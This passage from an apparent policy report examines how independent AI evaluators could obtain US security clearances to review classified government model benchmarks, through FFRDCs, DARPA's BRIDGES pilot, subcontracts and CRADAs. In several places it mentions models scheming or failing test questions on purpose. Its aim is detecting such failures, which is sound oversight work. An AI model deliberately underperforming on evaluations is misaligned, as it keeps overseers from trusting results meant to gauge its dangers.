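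Work abroad requires extra terms in her agreement. If the contractor sent her to London to compare classified results with the UK's AI Security Institute, the agreement would have to identify the contract and the level of information involved, and forbid her to disclose the information to anyone except the US government or the foreign government she was meeting.

A contractor could hire all four reviewers this way if the contract needed four. They could then check one another's reading of the transcripts, which a reviewer appointed alone by the government couldn't arrange. As with an appointment, though, the nonprofit couldn't endorse the result. The contractor would control what went into the report to the agency, and a reviewer's access would end when the contractor no longer needed her.

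### Joint appointments at national laboratories

A joint appointment puts the reviewer on the host's staff while she keeps her post elsewhere. Energy Department laboratories share some professors with universities this way, and the two employers agree on how to divide each professor's time and salary.

| | Consultant to a contractor | Joint appointment at an Energy Department laboratory |
|---|---|---|
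| Position | Outside adviser under contract | Member of the laboratory's staff |
| Pay | From the contractor, directly to her | Usually shared between the two employers |
| Who decides on her clearance | Usually DCSA | The Energy Department |
| Suits | A few days or weeks on one contract | Months or years of work on successive models |
| Main drawback | Little say over the final report | Her home employer must give up part of her time |

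The Energy Department has its own clearances, called L and Q. An L requires the same tier of background investigation as a Secret clearance, and a Q requires the same tier as Top Secret. The department controls most access to Restricted Data, so one of its laboratories is the obvious host for a professor who wants to test what models know about nuclear weapons.

Joint appointments mostly suit universities. A reviewer from a nonprofit might find it easier to consult for a laboratory or take leave to work there.

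### The rules that bind the hosts

Many of the likely hosts are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). These are private bodies that meet long-term research needs an agency's own staff and ordinary contractors could not meet as well. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm can run one. The agency that funds and oversees an FFRDC is also called its sponsor, but this role involves far more than requesting a facility clearance.

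An FFRDC has more access to government data and to suppliers' sensitive and proprietary data than an ordinary contractor does. In return, it must act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", avoid organisational conflicts of interest and fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor. An FFRDC might therefore turn away a reviewer whose usual employer is paid by the developer whose system is being reviewed.

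The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* limits each agreement between an agency and a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) to five years, though the agency can renew it after a review. The agreement or the agency's policies must specify whether the FFRDC can work for anyone other than its sponsor, and must bar it from competing with private firms for most federal work.

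An FFRDC may work for an agency other than its sponsor only if the private sector can't supply what that agency needs. If CAISI wanted help from Lincoln Laboratory, which the Defense Department sponsors, it might have to explain why no private organisation could do the job. That would be harder to argue if a cleared nonprofit evaluator offered the same tests.

The government has rewritten its purchasing rules but kept the basic policies on FFRDCs. The Department of Energy's *Class Deviation Findings and Determination* (2025) adopted the new version in August 2025 and describes the changes to these policies as plain-language improvements. The Defense Department switched to the new rules on 1 February 2026.

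The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35* adds two provisions that could affect AI testing:

- **Board members.** The department can't fund an FFRDC if one of its directors also sits on the board of a company with a Defense contract, unless the department has approved the FFRDC's conflict-of-interest policy. An AI executive on the board could trigger this rule.
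- **Research competitions.** Three FFRDCs that work mainly as laboratories may respond to announcements for research programmes. They are Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit. They could therefore propose research on AI testing without waiting for a sponsor to assign it.

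Nearly all the Energy Department's national laboratories are FFRDCs too. The contract to run each of these laboratories also serves as its sponsoring agreement, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024).

A university affiliated research center (UARC) is a university unit with a long-term Defense Department research contract. The best known is the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Defense policy and its contract limit what a UARC can do, but it often has more freedom than an FFRDC to compete for work. A University of Maryland professor could look to the university's UARC, the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, for classified work, even though Maryland generally keeps classified projects out of academic departments.

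Commerce already sponsors one FFRDC, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which MITRE runs for NIST. This centre might be the simplest host for a CAISI project because Commerce would not have to use another agency's. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the centre works on security rather than general model evaluation. A test of cyberattack skills would therefore suit it better than a test for deception.

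### Cleared nonprofits and their work on AI

RAND, MITRE and IDA are all nonprofits that do classified work, so nonprofit status is no bar to a facility clearance. They run federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which give them a continuing need for classified access. The hypothetical nonprofit has no standing government work.

A cleared nonprofit can also take foundation money for other projects. RAND, for example, funded *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) with gifts from the foundation Open Philanthropy and other donors, as well as its own income. The study examined seven sets of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew on interviews with experts from government and AI companies. It sets out four ways to improve developers' security, ranging from compulsory federal standards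 to voluntary cooperation, which could include giving developers more access to the government's personnel vetting. The study covers how developers protect their models, not what the models can do.

MITRE has done work closer to a reviewer's job. In February 2025 its researchers published OCCULT, a framework for testing whether language models could help with cyberattacks. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered more than 90% of the questions in one of OCCULT's multiple-choice tests.

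In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had worked with Energy Department laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages US nuclear weapons, on a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology. In early tests, the classifier distinguished worrying conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. This is a useful precedent because people with classified knowledge helped build a tool that a company could use on its ordinary systems.

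These projects don't show that the hosts can test every danger a frontier model might pose. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a national AI laboratory notes that the Software Engineering Institute focuses on defence uses of AI, and that Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI for scientific discovery. The proposal argues for a new laboratory, so stressing the gaps helps its case. The hosts may also have done classified evaluations in 2025 and 2026. Even so, a reviewer who specialises in scheming could bring skills that a host lacks.

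### A proposal to make FFRDCs the assessors

On 9 October 2026, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors under Executive Order 14409, which created the classified cyber benchmark. The memo also appears in the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

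Liu mainly objects to the current arrangement because the NSA helps write the benchmark and its director then decides which models meet the threshold. With no outside check, the agency could wrongly label a harmless model as covered, which would delay its release and waste government resources. It could also miss a dangerous one. Developers might be less willing to join a voluntary scheme if they can't tell whether the agency treats companies consistently.

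The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, the Defense Department assigns the test to an FFRDC, and the developer gives the FFRDC access.
3. The FFRDC tests the model in an isolated, secure system and keeps full logs.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report on whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short or remains undetermined.
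5. The NSA director uses the report to decide whether the model is covered.

Liu names four candidates: Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, and MITRE's National Security Engineering Center. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. CAISI, by contrast, has a limited budget and may struggle to test enough models within the 30 days the order allows for government access.

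The candidates also don't depend on developers for their income. Few organisations other than government bodies can test a leading model without its developer's money or goodwill. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes further, arguing that AI safety claims still rest entirely on developers' own tests or on outside assessors whom the developers choose, but CAISI's evaluations are an exception.

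The role has precedents. The Software Engineering Institute helped the Defense Department develop a cybersecurity certification for its contractors. FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, uses outside assessors to check security, while federal officials make the final decision.

Liu suggests a budget of $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million for each later year, or a smaller one-year pilot. The FFRDCs would start with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year. At those rates, each evaluation would cost roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million after the first year.

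The programme would need an estimated 38 to 58 staff-years of technical work each year, less than 1% of the 6,053 that Congress lets the Defense Department assign to FFRDCs. About 20 to 30 of these would go to the evaluations. That is slightly more than one staff-year per model, so evaluating a model in 30 days would take roughly 12 to 16 full-time people. Four reviewers from a nonprofit could strengthen such a team but not replace it.

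Liu describes the staffing figures as very general. The public also can't see how the department divides its existing staff-years among FFRDCs, so it is hard to tell what other work the tests would displace.

### Independent of developers but not of government

The proposal's weakness is that the assessor would depend on the department whose benchmark it was using. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors all four candidates and would pay for the tests. The NSA is also the main sponsor of IDA's Center for Communications and Computing. An FFRDC relies on its sponsor to renew its agreement, so its managers would have a reason to avoid embarrassing the NSA.

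Liu accepts that FFRDCs "are not perfectly insulated" and that the NSA and the Defense Department would remain central, but argues that the evidence would still come from a separate body that gains nothing from the final decision. This would be an improvement because an NSA director who rejected the assessor's finding would have to overrule a written report backed by full logs, which an inspector general or a congressional committee could later examine.

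But the assessor would mainly apply a finished benchmark. It could do its job correctly and still pass a dangerous model, just like an appointed reviewer who doesn't choose the question. The benchmark would also remain classified, so developers still couldn't examine it, and that was one of Liu's reasons for change. FedRAMP's assessors, by contrast, work from public security requirements that anyone can criticise.

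FFRDCs aren't automatically independent of developers either. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, whether an FFRDC can work for outsiders, including profit-making companies, depends on its sponsoring agreement, so Liu's assumption that these agreements prevent developers from funding FFRDCs may not hold. The ban on FFRDCs competing with private firms also need not cover the rest of the parent organisation. Carnegie Mellon, for example, could accept money from a developer for campus research while its Software Engineering Institute tested that developer's model. The Defense Department should clearly ban developer funding in the assessor's contract and require the parent organisation to disclose its ties to developers.

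GAO has criticised the government's management of FFRDCs, citing weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition and centres taking on work beyond their original purpose. Liu replies that these problems don't significantly reduce the centres' technical ability. That may be true, but oversight matters a great deal when the public can't read the assessor's report.

The government could make the check more independent by choosing an assessor that the Defense Department doesn't sponsor. An Energy Department laboratory would be a good candidate, because the order didn't put that department in charge of the benchmark. The assessor could check the questions and threshold as well as the model's score. It could also hire reviewers from universities and nonprofits as consultants and promise to include any disagreement in its report.

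The federation's proposed national AI laboratory is another possible host. Commerce would sponsor it as a new FFRDC, starting with dozens of staff and a budget of a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up. The laboratory could pay more than the civil service, whose salary cap is often half of what AI companies pay new PhDs and a fifth of what they pay senior researchers.

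Such a laboratory could check the NSA's benchmark without relying on Defense Department money. It would be less convincing as a check on CAISI, because Commerce would oversee both, and the federation wants the two to work closely and exchange staff.

### The 1996 cryptography study

A study by the National Academies, a private nonprofit that advises the government, used a different kind of host. In November 1993, during the dispute over the Clipper encryption chip, Congress asked for an independent review of national cryptography policy. The law directed the Secretary of Defense to request the study and to order the NSA to cooperate fully. The Defense and Commerce departments paid for it.

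The result was the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The council, which ran studies for the Academies, appointed a committee of 16 chaired by Kenneth Dam, a law professor. The members included a retired NSA official, people from RAND, Citicorp and AT&T Bell Laboratories, and Martin Hellman, who had made suggestions for the SKIPJACK review. Thirteen of the 16 held security clearances.

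The committee had to consider whether outsiders could sensibly debate the subject. It quoted a 1982 article by Bobby Inman, then deputy director of the CIA, who argued that the reasons for keeping information secret are often more sensitive than the information itself. Inman thought the public could not feasibly review the classified information behind secrecy decisions.

According to the National Research Council, the 13 cleared members concluded that people could reasonably debate national cryptography policy without classified information. Classified details mattered for particular operations but were not central to the arguments for or against a policy. This conclusion carried more weight than the same claim from outsiders, because the government could not easily reply that the members would think differently if they knew the secrets. The three members without clearances could not check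 the conclusion for themselves.

The committee also showed that a government-funded report can criticise government policy. While the administration was promoting systems like Clipper and restricting exports of strong encryption, the committee found national policy inadequate and recommended changing it to support the broad use of cryptography. However, the committee was a temporary body that Congress had requested, and its members did not need a sponsor to renew a five-year agreement.

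Academics can get access through a cleared host without their work leading to a public report. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the government, completed an earlier study on the same subject, encryption and privacy, through an office at MITRE in August 1993. The 1996 committee drew on that study but listed it as unpublished.

The committee's distinction between policy and operations is useful for AI. People can argue without clearances about whether the NSA should both set a threshold and apply it, or whether outside reviewers should take part, but they need classified access to check whether a particular model crossed a Secret threshold. The 1996 committee's study took more than two years, so a similar committee would be too slow to check individual models, but it could examine the benchmark's overall design.

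The comparison is weaker in one respect. Much of the cryptography policy the committee examined was public, including the Clipper plan and the export rules. The government has withheld the AI framework itself, so even the policy debate must proceed without the main document.

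## Agreements that would sponsor an evaluator directly

A reviewer who works for an agency or a cleared host can't take classified evidence back to her own organisation. To check her reading of the evidence and endorse the result, that organisation needs its own facility clearance, and therefore an agreement with the government that requires classified access. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, used its existing powers to write such an agreement for small companies in 2023. No agency seems to have written one for AI evaluators.

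### DARPA's BRIDGES pilot

DARPA wanted ideas from companies that had never done classified work, but these companies needed a facility clearance to win a classified contract and a contract to get the clearance. DARPA (2022) announced a pilot to solve this problem, called Bringing Classified Innovation to Defense and Government Systems (BRIDGES).

DARPA's *Bringing Classified Innovation to Defense and Government Systems (BRIDGES)* solicitation (2022) required applicants to be small businesses or "nontraditional defense contractors" without a facility clearance. DARPA planned to publish topics starting in April 2023. Applicants had 45 days to respond to each one, and DARPA could accept later proposals for up to a year if it had money left.

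Proposals could be up to four pages long and had to be unclassified. DARPA judged, in order of importance, whether the applicant understood the problem, could produce new ideas, and could be useful to the department. It assessed each proposal separately instead of ranking them, and aimed to reply within 20 business days. It expected to take six to ten companies per topic. SpaceNews reported that DARPA chose Scout Space, a Virginia start-up that makes satellite software and sensors, for a proposal on autonomous responses to threats in space.

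The agreement is the part that an AI agency could copy. All the members joined a single research agreement with DARPA, an "other transaction", which is a flexible kind of contract outside the normal purchasing rules. They also signed a separate agreement with one another. MITRE led the consortium, paid the members and lent them classified rooms in Massachusetts and Virginia.

According to DARPA's *BRIDGES*, an FAQ page for applicants, members had to attend quarterly classified meetings, discuss defence problems with officials, and write classified white papers and bids, but they didn't have to build anything. Since learning about the classified problem was part of the work, members needed access to do any of it, and the agreement counted as a classified contract from the day they joined.

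The sponsorship then had five steps:

1. DARPA added the company to the consortium agreement, which it expected to take no more than a couple of days.
2. The company filled in DCSA's sponsorship form and sent it to DARPA.
3. DARPA added the company to the consortium's DD Form 254 and sent both forms to DCSA.
4. DCSA reviewed the company and investigated its key managers at the same time.
5. Once DCSA had cleared the company, the company could request clearances for its other staff.

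DARPA paid each member $50,000 a year and required it to contribute the same amount. A company that stayed for the full 30 months would have received $125,000, which is not much for an organisation that has to run a security programme, so the main benefits of membership were sponsorship and access to rooms.

The pilot changed who could get a sponsor but did not change DCSA's review. DARPA estimated four to six months for a Secret facility clearance and about three months for a full Secret personnel clearance. The three-month estimate looks optimistic, since contractors' first Secret clearances have recently averaged 197 days. DARPA doesn't seem to have published how long the pilot's members waited.

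Chang, in *DARPA's BRIDGES Program Offers Pathfinder for Acquisition Innovation*, reports that DARPA selected 19 companies and sponsored them for clearances that would last until September 2026. The consortium held its final meeting on 24–25 July 2025, and DARPA planned to close the pilot that September. (A trade report by Perez calls BRIDGES a 30-day pilot, but it ran for 30 months.)

To keep its clearance after the pilot, a company had to "graduate" by winning a classified contract elsewhere. There seems to be no public count of how many did. That count would be more informative about the model than the 19 admissions, because a company whose clearance ends with the pilot is roughly where it started.

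### TurboFCL and the successors to BRIDGES

The BRIDGES companies struggled with the paperwork even though they had a willing sponsor. According to DARPA's *SBIR* page on the project, they misunderstood what the forms required, filled them in wrongly and misjudged the deadlines. DCSA rejected some of their packages, and DARPA's security staff had to spend time answering questions.

DARPA responded with TurboFCL, plain-English software for preparing a clearance package. ClearanceJobs reports that DARPA has since opened the test version to any organisation pursuing a facility clearance, so a sponsored evaluator could use it. The software doesn't connect to DCSA's systems or find applicants a sponsor. Access is free only through December 2026, after which DARPA plans a commercial version.

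The Space Force's Commercial Space Office and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) want to continue the BRIDGES idea. The Space Force office told Chang that it hoped to copy the model, which would suit companies with space technology. DIU plans to sponsor companies through its Bridge Program in exchange for information about their products, but its *Work With Us* page lists no current openings under the program. The page describes CLASS ACT (Classified Access to Address Critical Technologies), a scheme meant to increase the number of "nontraditional entities" with Top Secret clearances. The scheme's topic is defence against unmanned systems at sea.

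"Entities" is a more promising word for a nonprofit than "companies", but an evaluator would have to wait for a topic it could honestly apply under. The programme also currently serves only companies DIU already works with, according to DIU's *Bridge Program* page.

DCSA has built a faster process for start-ups backed by venture capital. According to Vincent, its chief operating officer told a conference in September that these companies now get facility clearances five to six times faster because DCSA handles the requirements in parallel and uses AI to sort cases. He did not say how long clearances took before. If they took the seven months that one large contractor reported to MITRE, they would now take five or six weeks, though a company whose managers have never held clearances would probably wait longer. Nothing in Vincent's report suggests that DCSA offers the process to nonprofits.

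### Whether a nonprofit could have joined

A nonprofit evaluator could probably have qualified for BRIDGES, though not as a small business, because federal rules require small businesses to operate for profit.

The definition of a nontraditional defense contractor is broader. It covers any "entity" that, for at least a year before the call for proposals, has had no Defense Department contract or subcontract subject to full cost accounting standards, which are detailed bookkeeping rules that mostly affect large defense contracts. The definition applies whether or not the entity is for-profit, and an evaluator that has never worked for the department would meet it.

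The solicitation refers to "companies" throughout, and Chang describes all 19 members as companies. A nonprofit applicant would have had to rely on the wording of the statute and a sympathetic programme manager. Such an applicant would have been wise to ask whether it was eligible before writing the proposal.

The "other transactions" that DIU uses for prototypes offer a clearer route, because the statute behind them names nonprofit research institutions alongside nontraditional contractors. The prototype could be a method for testing AI on cyber questions classified Secret. DIU lists three ways for a project to qualify: a nontraditional contractor contributes significantly, every participant is a small business or nontraditional contractor, or sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost. Foundations can't sponsor an evaluator, but their money could help a project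 meet that last condition. It could presumably also have covered a nonprofit's half of the BRIDGES budget.

The source of that money still matters. DARPA advised applicants to read the foreign interests form before they proposed anything.

### Classified subcontracts

A subcontract is the usual way for an uncleared organisation to get a sponsor, and it was the hypothetical nonprofit's best prospect. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires the prime contractor to have a matching clearance even if only the subcontractor will see classified information. A developer without a clearance therefore can't accept an agency's classified testing contract and pass the classified work to an evaluator.

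The same section lets a contractor name employees who need classified access to negotiate a contract or prepare a bid. DCSA will then process their personnel clearances alongside the facility clearance, which doesn't have to wait for theirs. This could save an evaluator months. Under BRIDGES, by contrast, companies submitted their other staff for clearance only after DCSA had cleared the company. An evaluator should therefore ask its sponsor whether the reviewers need to see part of the test set during negotiations, for instance to estimate how long the work will take.

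MITRE wants the Defense Department to study the disadvantages for smaller firms of being sponsored by prime contractors, including how much the sponsor controls their access to government customers. That control would matter to an evaluator if its sponsor decided who briefed the agency on the evaluator's findings.

### Research agreements and grants

NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds open-source software that lets organisations compute on data together without handing it over. Other evaluators could cite this agreement when they approach CAISI.

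A similar agreement could support a clearance if it included a task that required reviewers to use classified information, such as testing privacy software on a Secret test set. Designing the software alone wouldn't require that information.

Who signs the agreement is a more awkward problem, because an agency's sponsorship requests come from its contracting offices, while federal laboratories sign CRADAs under their separate powers to share technology. CAISI could therefore have a valid classified agreement under which its own signatory can't request sponsorship. It would have to persuade a Commerce contracting office to submit the request for work that office hadn't bought. It would also need a ruling on whether Commerce's policy of awarding classified contracts only to cleared companies extends to research agreements. The regulations alone don't settle whether the office would submit the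 request or whether the policy applies, so an evaluator should get both answers in writing before it spends a year on the technical terms.

A CRADA provides no federal money, so the hypothetical nonprofit would also have to pay for its security programme and its reviewers' salaries from donations or fees.

Grants and cooperative agreements provide money, but federal law reserves them for projects that mainly support a public purpose. An agency that wants a service for itself is supposed to sign a procurement contract. A project to develop better methods for detecting deliberate failure could fit a cooperative agreement, with CAISI's staff taking part and one stage of the work done in a classified room. Checking one model's scores before its release would look much more like a service.

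University researchers might find a cooperative agreement easier to accept than a contract, since they could still publish most of the project. Their universities' rules would still restrict the classified stage.

### A limited facility clearance

A limited facility clearance covers one contract and only the sponsoring agency's information, so its scope may suit a small evaluator with one project. DCSA still makes its usual checks, including those on the seven directors, the foreign donor and the officers' backgrounds. The regulation's text on these clearances contains no promise of a faster decision.

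It is also less useful than a normal clearance. A cleared contractor can't request one, so the evaluator needs an agency's contracting office to request it. An evaluator that works for two agencies may need two such clearances.

It may be most useful for persuading a nervous agency. An NSA official who would never support general access for an AI safety nonprofit might accept access to one test set for one review. The official would still have to show a compelling need, which probably means explaining why government staff or an already cleared contractor couldn't do the job. A good argument is that the agency has tried to find out whether a model is failing questions on purpose and lacks people who can tell. That the public would trust an outsider more is also a respectable reason, but a security office may not find it compelling.

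This clearance is separate from the limited eligibility available to organisations with unresolved foreign influence.

### Schemes for infrastructure operators and nuclear businesses

The Department of Homeland Security's programme for critical infrastructure would appeal to a small organisation because the department does much of the security work itself. Under section 117.22 of the NISPOM, reproduced in FindLaw's *DHS CCIPP*, the department decides who is eligible for a personnel clearance and takes on responsibilities similar to those of a facility security officer. A participating organisation names one security contact and one executive to sign the agreement.

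An evaluator would struggle to qualify for the programme, which exists to share classified cybersecurity information with private organisations that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. Testing a bank's AI system doesn't make an evaluator the bank's operator. A cloud company that hosts frontier models might have a better claim, and could learn about threats to its data centres, but taking part wouldn't entitle it to bring in an outside reviewer.

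The programme also would not suit the work. It deals with cybersecurity, not biological weapons or scheming, and it exists to warn operators about threats, not to have anyone check a government test. CISA, the Homeland Security agency that helped write the cyber benchmark, could still hire an evaluator under an ordinary classified contract. The Defense Department would then be responsible for the evaluator's clearance, according to the eCFR.

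The Energy Department runs the only scheme covered here that lets a private party apply without waiting for a sponsor. Part 725 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets people and organisations request an access permit for Restricted Data, the legal category of nuclear secrets, if they need it in their business, trade or profession. The natural applicant is a company that wants to enrich uranium for power stations. The permit holder must still get its people cleared and protect the data it receives.

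These permits cover civil uses of nuclear energy. An evaluator testing whether a model can explain weapon design needs different data, so a permit is unlikely to help. An evaluator that tests models for the civil nuclear industry might be able to argue for one, though the application would be unusual.

The permits show that the government can allow private parties to start the clearance process. It did so for an industry that could not exist without some government secrets. AI evaluators can still do most of their work without classified information, so they have a weaker case for the same concession.

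### Conversations with people whose employer has no clearance

The DOD Enhanced Security Program, which dates from 2022, clears experts without clearing their employers. It lets officials hold classified conversations, up to Secret, with industry specialists and senior leaders who don't already have a clearance. It excludes companies that hold a facility clearance or are applying for one.

None of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of the programme. When the interviewers described it, the companies liked the idea but doubted its value, because most of the work that interested them was Top Secret and they could do little more than talk.

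A conversation at the Secret level could be worth more to an AI evaluator than to a vendor. NSA staff could explain how they chose the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the evaluator's specialists could tell them where the method looks weak. If the department cleared two or three people from the same evaluator, those people could discuss what they heard with one another. But they would be advising on a description of the test without having examined the results. CAISI couldn't use the programme on its own because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

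MITRE recommends raising the programme's limit to Top Secret and letting a few of a company's experts use it to read and answer classified solicitations. If the company then reached the final round, its sponsor would immediately request a facility clearance. This would help evaluators that can't bid because they can't read the solicitation. But an interim Top Secret clearance under the programme takes about 180 days, longer than most bidding periods.

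### Proposals for reform

Most of the proposals in circulation would improve access to rooms, forms or solicitations, and would leave the sponsorship requirement alone.

MITRE's proposals go furthest. It wants the DD Form 254 ready when an agency invites bids, and it wants contracting offices to request clearances within a short period, such as ten business days, of receiving a company's details. It also wants DCSA to stop giving requests lower priority merely because the agency has not yet awarded the contract. Cleared companies without secure space could read classified solicitations and write their bids in government-run rooms. MITRE found that gaps in law or basic policy rarely caused the problems companies described. If that is right, an agency could sponsor an AI evaluator now, and priorities and habit explain why none has.

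MITRE wrote for the Defense Department about the department's suppliers, so its recommendations would benefit an evaluator only incidentally. It recommends that DCSA adopt tools like TurboFCL, but it may have an interest in their adoption because it led the BRIDGES consortium, where TurboFCL began.

The Federation of American Scientists has drafted legislation for its shared-space pilot, which the Defense Department would have 180 days to start. The space would be for work under existing classified contracts, so an evaluator still seeking its first could not use it. The House bill on accreditation would not help that evaluator either, because it covers places to work rather than permission to see classified information. Similarly, Holland & Knight (2026) notes that a company still needs a facility clearance to perform a classified contract in one of the Defense Department's new mobile secure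 rooms.

Proposals for independent AI assessment tend to avoid the problem of sponsoring evaluators for clearances. The October plan to test models at federally funded research centres relies on bodies that already have them. This is sensible if the aim is to start quickly, but it doesn't help the evaluators that have spent years learning to detect scheming get clearances.

The missing proposal would have Congress or the president direct one agency to sponsor a small number of independent AI evaluators, pay their security costs and guarantee them work for several years. DCSA could apply its current rules to each evaluator.

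### A consortium of five evaluators

Suppose the NSA copies BRIDGES to get outside checks on its cyber benchmark. It chooses five US nonprofits like the hypothetical one, each with four reviewers and no clearance. The agreement requires the nonprofits to examine Secret questions and model answers for signs that a model failed on purpose. A cleared host leads the consortium and provides the rooms and computers.

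The dates below assume DARPA's periods for proposals and decisions, two weeks for the evaluators to sign, two weeks for the NSA to prepare the forms, and about a month for DCSA to accept the requests. The remaining steps follow the timetable for the single nonprofit and assume that every package is accepted the first time.

| Step | Who decides | Date | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | NSA | 4 January 2027 | The NSA sees no need for outsiders |
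| Proposals due | Evaluators | 18 February | Evaluators object to secrecy terms |
| Members chosen | NSA | 18 March | The NSA avoids likely critics |
| Agreement signed | NSA and evaluators | 1 April | No deal on publication |
| Sponsorship requests sent | NSA | 15 April | The form doesn't explain the need for access |
| Requests accepted, welcome emails sent | DCSA | 17 May | DCSA can't reach the NSA's contact |
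| Packages submitted | Evaluators | 4 June | Bylaws contradict the list of managers |
| Packages approved | DCSA | 18 June | Errors on the foreign interests form |
| Questionnaires submitted | Officers and reviewers | 30 June | A reviewer is not a US citizen |
| Final facility clearances | DCSA | 13 January 2028 | A slow investigation or unresolved foreign influence |

The whole process takes just over a year. Interim clearances could let some of the evaluators begin in summer or autumn 2027, but not those whose foreign ties DCSA was still reviewing.

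If the NSA arranges for the reviewers to see classified material during negotiations, DCSA can process them alongside the officers. At the average of 197 days, they would be cleared on 13 January 2028, the same day as the facility clearances. If they have to wait for the facility clearances before filing, the average case would finish on 28 July 2028. The NSA would have to plan for the early access before signing, since the rule covers access during negotiation or bidding.

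DCSA returns 67% of the packages it receives, so it is very unlikely that all five will pass the first time. If that rate applied to each evaluator independently, the chance would be about 0.4%, and we would expect three or four packages to come back. The NSA should therefore let each evaluator start work when its own clearance arrives instead of waiting for the group.

Another burden is that the consortium needs 35 personnel clearances, seven for each nonprofit, and 15 of those people have to be cleared before all five organisations can be. The evaluators might reduce this by creating a joint organisation, which could hold a facility clearance if it were a separate legal body and not just a contract. With three officers and 20 reviewers, it would need 23 personnel clearances, and only the officers' could delay the facility clearance. DCSA would still look at the five founders and their donors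 if they controlled the new body. The founders would have no access to classified information, so the joint organisation would have to sign the findings.

DARPA's rate of $50,000 a year would be too low. At the hypothetical nonprofit's costs, five security programmes would cost between $545,000 and $690,000 a year, excluding the model reviews themselves. Requiring evaluators to match the government's money would leave them with more to raise, and they might seek it from developers or foreign donors.

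Some BRIDGES terms would also be unsuitable for an evaluator reviewing the sponsor's own work. The programme manager had discretion over membership, which is reasonable when members are offering inventions. But an evaluator that could lose its place, and then its clearance, after a critical report would have a strong reason to soften its criticism. The agreement should fix each member's term, allow removal only for security breaches or failure to do the work, and set a deadline for clearing a public summary. It should also provide work for at least two or three years, so that clearances don't lapse between reviews.

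CAISI would be a more natural sponsor for such a consortium, because its testing covers more than cyberattacks and it didn't write the NSA's benchmark. But Commerce's policy on classified awards could prevent the agreement from being signed, and CAISI would need the NSA's permission to show anyone the benchmark. The NSA has neither problem, but it would be choosing and paying the people who check its work. DARPA might be a workable compromise as sponsor, with CAISI setting the technical questions. DARPA has run a similar consortium before and had no named role in the benchmark, although it belongs to the same department as the NSA and would also need the NSA's consent to share the benchmark.
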